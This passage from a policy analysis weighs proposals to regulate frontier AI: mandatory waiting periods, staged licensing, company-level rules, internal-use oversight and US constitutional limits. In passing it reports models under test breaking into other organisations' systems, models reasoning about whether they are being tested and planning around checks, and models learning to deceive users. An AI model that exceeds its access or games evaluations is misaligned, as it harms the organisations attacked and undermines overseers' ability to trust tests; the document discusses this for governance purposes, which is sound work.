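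The outline does not specify what counts as an unacceptable risk or who would prove it. It also says companies should share sensitive information with "independent evaluators and/or regulators". If a law kept that "or", a company could share the information only with an evaluator, and no official would see it.

Amodei now says that federal rules should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with them should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). This differs considerably from the October draft, at least in emphasis. But the essay lists aims, without the section numbers and legal definitions the draft had, so legislators won't know how far Anthropic has moved until they see its revised text.

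#### How the waiting period would work

Amodei suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially. During the wait, a company could test the model, and perhaps sell it, but could not use it to improve future frontier models.

If the waiting period for Mythos Preview had started on 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got the model, it would have ended between 25 April and 25 May. Outside partners, who got the model on 7 April, would have been using it for at least 18 days before Anthropic's researchers could use it to work on its successor. A company's own researchers usually benefit first, so the wait could shrink the advantage a developer gets from keeping a model to itself.

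The rule would be hard to define. It applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it through small daily improvements, as it could under the state laws. Comparing each version with the last one that had completed its wait would prevent this. The same work can also serve two purposes, since code that makes a chatbot cheaper to run may also make the next training run cheaper. Only someone inside the company could check how staff were using a model, so the waiting period depends heavily on embedded evaluators.

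As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research into better capabilities. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants for every company. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work, and says no incident prompted the delay. Amodei says he wants a law because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. A company that waits alone also loses time to its rivals.

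The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects, assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
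| Wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they depend on the group's own model of AI progress. The delays are short because research continues during a wait, with researchers using an older model. Lifland estimates that postponing one pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the figure may be slightly higher, since Anthropic's other research continues.

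### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios report. Strictly, the term means that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control, but critics of AI companies often use it for large companies that support rules because they will hurt smaller rivals more. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion.

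The companies have something to gain from their proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow while preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern may be genuine but that nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself. Amodei also rejects relying on self-restraint, as does OpenAI in its blueprint, which leaves decisions about the pace of AI to democratic governments. The companies' interests are a reason to read their proposals closely, but the effect on competitors depends on the content of the rules.

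The thresholds exempt most small companies. A start-up below $500 million in AI revenue and $1 billion in research spending would have no obligations under Anthropic's framework. The relative cost would be highest for companies just above the thresholds. If reports, evaluators and security tests cost $10 million a year, they would take 1% of a $1 billion research budget but only 0.01% of a $100 billion one. An added cost of 1% would be a nuisance to a new competitor but would seldom stop it. Khan calls OpenAI's version of these requirements a "tollbooth" at the entrance to the frontier, and notes that OpenAI hasn't said where the threshold would be or who would pay.

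The waiting period might help rivals. If "significantly greater capabilities" means greater than any existing model's, only the leading developer would have to wait, and the others could catch up. If it means greater than the developer's own previous model, every developer would wait equally long, but the one whose models contribute most to its research would lose the most. In late 2026, that could well be Anthropic.

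The charge fits other parts of the proposals better. A general limit on the pace of progress could make it harder for the second-placed company to overtake the leader. Amodei also wants a crackdown on distillation, which would protect Anthropic's models from cheaper imitations as well as keep dangerous abilities away from China. OpenAI's plan risks capture in the strict sense, because CAISI would work out with the developers how to measure self-improvement, using measurements that the developers supplied. Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, and suggests that government staff could do the assessments themselves, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine.

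In September Sacks said that developers were responsible for making their technology safe and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Leaving safety to developers avoids rules that favour large companies, but a developer that takes time to be careful would still fall behind one that doesn't.

### Whether they are strong enough

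The complaint that proposals are too weak is well founded for OpenAI's blueprint and the October draft. The blueprint gives the government no power to stop anything, and the draft makes that power so hard to use that a dangerous model could remain available during a legal dispute. OpenAI's leaders have since said that companies should prove their safety measures work before building more capable systems, AIAIAI.FYI reports. This goes well beyond June's pre-release test because it would apply to development, but OpenAI has not turned it into a detailed rule.

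Amodei's November principles are much stronger, and Lifland supports the risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators and power to block. But Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe may take many years, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He relies instead on export controls and better security to preserve the American lead.

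Amodei estimates in the September essay that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By Lifland's figures, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would add only two to five months. The rest would have to come from blocking dangerous training runs or from the fifth principle, the industry-wide limit on pace. Amodei prefers to tie that limit to safety, so that companies could not go ahead with a model above a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safeguards. Lifland would cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, because regulators can measure computing power more easily than they can judge whether a safeguard is good enough.

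## Proposals from researchers for approval and company-level rules

Amodei's November principles would let a government block training and internal use, but they don't include a way for an official to decide when to do so. Researchers have worked on that problem since 2023. Some propose requiring companies to get permission at set stages of a model's life. Others propose regulating the largest developers as organisations, whatever models they have, or writing rules specifically for internal use.

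### Permission by stages

An approval regime forbids an activity until an authority permits it. Requiring a licence lets the authority object before a company acts, whereas an authority that can only impose fines must wait until the company has broken a rule. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out an early version for AI, and its contributors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, universities and think tanks.

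Some researchers considered a licence for wide release, similar to drug approval, and thought it might not be enough. Someone could steal a model before its release, and staff and paid testers would already be using it. A company might also keep the model and sell only the inventions it produced. The researchers therefore suggested a second licence, for development. It could require a company to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have imposed similar duties before training, but would not have required companies to get permission first.

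The paper argued that licensing would be justified only for the riskiest AI, where the evidence pointed to large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate, and that it could be excessive for the models of 2023. The break-ins of 2026 are good evidence that weaker rules are inadequate, since existing law did little about them, but poorer evidence of large-scale harm, because the damage was small.

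Later work helps to fill in the stages. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a regime that would control training, the publication of weights and customers' online access. For internal use, Delaney and colleagues want a company to write a risk report whenever it gives staff a substantially more capable or riskier model, arguing why this is safe. A legislature could turn that report into an approval stage by forbidding the use until an official had accepted it. Put together, these ideas give a regime like this:

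| Stage | What the developer would submit | What the authority would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned computing power and data, a forecast of capabilities, test results for the previous model, security measures | Whether the company can carry out the run safely, and when it must stop to test |
| Before internal use | Test results, which staff and systems the model will work with, how the company will monitor it | Whether staff may use it, and with what permissions |
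| Before release | Full evaluations, outside testers' findings, safeguards against misuse | Free release, restricted release or none |

Anderljung and colleagues outline four outcomes for the last stage. A model with no severe risk would face no extra limits. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer would restrict who could get the weights and watch for problems, perhaps for 12 months. A model with some severe risks and some safe uses would need strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers. The developer would not release a model whose severe risks nobody could reliably reduce, and further experiments on it might need official approval.

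The main drawback is delay. If an authority had taken 30 days to review Claude Mythos Preview, instead of the 24 hours Anthropic took, staff would have waited from 24 February until 26 March. The outside partners might also have got the model a month later.

### Comparisons with drugs, reactors and aircraft

Mark and Scher like the staged oversight of new drugs because the regulator takes part throughout, which makes surprises after approval less likely. An AI authority could similarly let 100 employees use a model first and review the results before 1,000 more get access.

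Unlike a drug compound stored in a freezer, an AI model can cause harm before release, and models under test have broken into other organisations' computers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that drug development is slow and changes little from year to year. A drug already on the market also rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does, whereas a developer can make a model riskier overnight with an update or a security lapse. A drug cannot recognise a clinical trial either, but *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of frontier AI, warns of a system that can "read the check and plan around it". Anthropic's models had already reasoned about whether they were in a simulation, although they reached the wrong answer.

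Nuclear plants need a construction permit and a separate operating licence, and their on-site inspectors have live access to monitoring data. The AI equivalent of these inspectors would be embedded evaluators with a government's powers. Mark and Scher also draw a parallel with reactors' required safety features, which for AI would include isolated networks and barriers that stop a model's weights from leaving.

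This comparison is weaker on what the inspector would check. Inspectors at a reactor can compare temperatures and pressures with limits that engineers have established over decades, but nobody has established such limits for an agent that does AI research. A reactor also stays in one place, whereas a thief can steal a whole model by copying its weights, and a company can move its next training run abroad. *Who Can Say No?* makes this objection to borrowed safety rules in general. Those rules were designed for slower technologies, within one country, and for harms that people could describe in advance and mostly undo.

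Anderljung and colleagues offer two less familiar precedents that fit development better. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before it can fly, with restrictions such as keeping away from crowded areas. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens must register with the US government, follow handling rules and admit inspectors. Possession is enough to trigger these duties, so a laboratory can't avoid them by not selling anything. However, the programme relies on a list of known organisms and toxins, and nobody can list dangerous models that companies haven't trained yet.

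### Judging a model that does not yet exist

An authority deciding whether to approve a training run would have only plans to examine. Caputo explains that scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict text, which matches its practical abilities only roughly, and that models sometimes turn out to have skills nobody expected. Anderljung and colleagues hoped researchers would find similar laws for dangerous capabilities. They also suggested testing copies of a model partway through training, which can take several months. Ball and Ramakrishnan are less hopeful, because they think capabilities are hardest to establish during training and that sometimes there may be no definite answer until training ends.

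The authority would therefore base its decision on a training permit mostly on the company, including its security, its record and what it promises to do if a test goes badly. The permit could be conditional. For example, the authority might approve the first half of a run, then allow the rest only if the model scored below an agreed level on a hacking test. A model could pass that test and still become dangerous later, when the company fine-tuned it or gave it better tools. But this seems better than a single decision at the start, because the authority could examine a partly trained model before most of the risk arose.

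### Regulating the company

If so much depends on the company, a law could regulate it directly, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. Their model is how American law treats banks and insurers, whose products change quickly and whose risks depend on how the whole firm behaves. (Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.) Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It doesn't depend on computing power, revenue or whether a model has been released. A start-up that spent $2 billion training a model and sold nothing would have to comply, though most duties under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act wouldn't apply to it.

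#### Why not regulate models or uses

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin their case against compute thresholds with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Both models relied on reasoning at run time, and a training threshold doesn't count the computing power this uses. Developers had also begun to put more computing power into the later stages of training. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that those stages used 10% to 20% of training compute, up from about 1%.

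Counting the operations is also difficult. Suppose a company plans a run of 8 × 10^25 operations, but the run fails 60% of the way through and the company restarts from a copy it saved at 30%. If the repeated work counts, the total rises to 1.04 × 10^26, which is over the American threshold. Legislators would also have to decide whether to count the computing power used to generate artificial training data, and how to treat a small model whose design came from a larger one. Each state could answer these questions differently.

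Some risks don't come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a training method, or a company might quietly abolish the committee that reviews its dangerous projects. A company might also connect a capable agent that knows nothing about pathogens to a weaker model that knows about them. A law that covered only models with proven dangerous abilities would give companies a reason not to look for those abilities.

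Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on uses would fail for a different reason. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can seldom detect or fix that. Such rules can also reach much further than anyone intended. HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs. They think an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement.

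#### What the company would have to do

The two authors take no position on how strict the duties should be. These could range from disclosing only a company's riskiest activities to site licences and constant inspection, as for nuclear plants. Between these extremes, a law could require a developer to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or to hire outside auditors before making its most dangerous decisions. This approach is compatible with an approval regime because, as Anderljung and colleagues note, a licence can apply to a company as well as to an activity.

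In one of their examples, which suits unreleased models particularly well, a company would report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in the models it was training, storing or using. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, whether it called that decision a release, an update or an experiment. Anthropic's decision to give staff Mythos Preview would very probably have qualified. This approach avoids having to decide when a constantly changing model has become a new one, but the company would still decide, at least initially, what counts as a large gain.

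#### Objections to company-level rules

A developer might split its spending among several subsidiaries so that none reached $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one. They add that so few firms work at the frontier that this would be obvious.

They admit they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to smaller developers. If a model well behind the frontier could help someone build a biological weapon, a law that applied only to the largest companies would not cover it. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement, so they favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

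Spending is also a proxy, with some of the same faults as computing power. If better methods let a company do for $300 million what once cost $1 billion, a dangerous developer could fall below the threshold. Still, an agency can check a company's accounts more easily than it can decide how to count a failed training run. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed less than three months after the paper came out, is close to a compromise the paper had called sensible. It uses a compute threshold to identify developers and then regulates some of their company-wide activities.

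### Options for internal use

Kwon and Casper map the choices for a legislature that wants to regulate internal use directly, without recommending any one of them.

| Problem | Option | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Which internal models to cover | Cover a model if the company relies on its work, or if it can reach sensitive systems or runs with reduced safeguards | Regulators depend on what the company tells them |
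| | Cover a model once it has used a set amount of computing power at run time | Easier to check, but may not match the risk |
| When to reassess a changing model | After certain test results, new uses or incidents | Companies may train models to pass the tests |
| | Continuous records, inspections and automated monitoring | A heavier burden, and regulators need experts |
| What regulators receive | Test data and methods as well as summaries | Needs secure facilities and trained staff |
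| How to enforce the rules | Fines linked to revenue, a ban on releases, or personal liability for executives who knowingly mislead | Someone has to detect the violation first |

A threshold for run-time computing shows how hard the first choice is. A law might cover an internal model once it has used 10^24 operations. A model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token, so it would reach the threshold after 500 billion tokens. A company running 5,000 agents, each processing 10 million tokens a day, would get there in ten days. With 50 agents, it would take almost three years, although a single agent might break into another company's systems on its first day. Legislators could cover any model that passed the threshold or had access to sensitive systems.

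Charnock and colleagues sort the information companies should disclose into four categories: what a model can do, how staff use it, what protections are in place and who makes the decisions. Regulators may know least about the last. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than on releases. An agency writing standards for those internal-use decisions would therefore first need to find out how companies make them now.

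Kwon and Casper's simplest suggestion is to apply the security and safety requirements for released models to comparable internal ones. This would stop a company from avoiding precautions by not releasing a model. But some precautions wouldn't suit internal models. Researchers often need versions that comply with any request, and a rule requiring internal models to refuse whatever the public product refuses would ban those versions. Internal rules would have to rely more on limiting access and monitoring what the model does.

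### Legal obstacles in the United States

Mark and Scher assess how American courts might treat an approval regime and a separate proposal to classify dangerous AI research as secret. Much depends on whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers AI models, which the Supreme Court has never decided. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model's help. They don't expect courts to protect model weights, because people don't use them to express ideas to each other.

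#### Free speech

A government that forbids speech in advance imposes a prior restraint. Courts presume an outright ban of this kind is unconstitutional and ask the government to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government failed this test in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

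Research classification would probably face the same test. The nearest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. In 1979 a district court stopped *The Progressive* from printing what the magazine said was the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. The government would have a weaker case for keeping AI research secret than it had for the bomb, because the incidents of 2026 are evidence of danger but hardly of irreparable damage to the country.

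Licensing is easier to defend. Courts can uphold a licensing law that affects speech if it sets clear standards, requires a prompt decision, allows judicial review, and makes the government justify any refusal. These safeguards might be unnecessary if a court found that the safety tests had nothing to do with what a model said. If the court found that the tests did concern what the model said, the government would need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons could meet that standard, because the Supreme Court has allowed limits on speech that might assist terrorists. They are less sure about tests for loss of control, a risk that some judges may find too speculative.

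The safeguards are hard to reconcile with the drug model. A drug company has to prove that its product is safe and effective, and a regulator with doubts can refuse approval. Under the speech rules, an AI authority with inconclusive test results would have to justify a refusal quickly. Training and internal use may raise fewer speech problems than release, since the company isn't publishing anything. But Mark and Scher warn that a complete ban on development would look much more like an unlawful prior restraint than a licence would, which is a problem for anyone who wants to pause AI research by law.

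#### Limits on agencies

An agency also needs clear authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency can't decide a question of major economic or political importance unless Congress has clearly given it that power. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Mark and Scher conclude that only a new law could support licensing for frontier AI. They advise Congress to specify the stage of development at which a company becomes entitled to proceed, because from then on the government would have to follow a fair procedure before refusing permission.

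Even with a new law, the agency might be too slow to keep up with new models. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a draft of a major rule. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time the agency spends writing the rule and answering comments. A separate approval process for government questionnaires can take more than 200 days. By comparison, OpenAI gave partners GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 and launched GPT-6 Astra 69 days later, so an agency could begin a rule about one model and finish it several models later.

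Congress could exempt the agency from these steps, as Mark and Scher recommend, and existing law already allows shortcuts for emergencies and military matters. The agency would still have to give reasons and evidence for each standard it set. Skipping public comment would also remove one of the few chances outsiders have to object, which seems a serious loss after the secrecy over the 2026 testing framework.

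*Who Can Say No?* proposes starting with contracts under which developers accept outside checks, so that experts can gain experience while legislators write the law. The paper acknowledges that a developer facing a halt to years of work could withdraw from the contract or move the project to another country, and that any limit would hold back only the company that reached it first.

### The case against approval regimes

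Anderljung and colleagues raise some of the best objections to their own proposal. Early rules may write today's poor understanding of AI into law. They can also burden the safety research they are supposed to encourage, and help established companies that can afford the paperwork. An agency without enough experts would depend on the developers for its judgements.

Approval also assumes that tests can show how a model will behave once people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor questioned this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), citing a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but much worse in hospitals. This is a serious problem if approval is a single decision before release, but less so if a model goes to a few users first and to more as evidence comes in.

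In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) predict that AI will transform society, but at a pace set mainly by how fast people and organisations can change. They criticise both those who rely chiefly on slowing AI down and those who treat existing institutions as fixed. They accept that slowing down can buy time, but expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Society therefore needs to become better at withstanding attacks and accidents, which they call the most neglected defence. They also argue for rethinking processes such as drug trials, often cited as a precedent for approval regimes, because slow trials could hold back the cures that AI helps to find.

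Resilience would have helped with the break-ins of 2026. Better security at Hugging Face or Services Australia might have stopped the models, regardless of which company built them or whether it had a licence. Resilience would also protect against models from countries that American licences don't cover. It offers less protection against a flaw that passes from one internal model to its successors, because that problem begins inside the developer, where other organisations' defences don't reach.

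How much this gap matters depends partly on how soon AI can do open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues see AI improving faster on tasks that are easy to check than on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote. This is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, because that finding concerned well-specified tasks. Kapoor's group plans to repeat its tests regularly with newer models, which would give legislators some evidence of how soon they might need a power over training.
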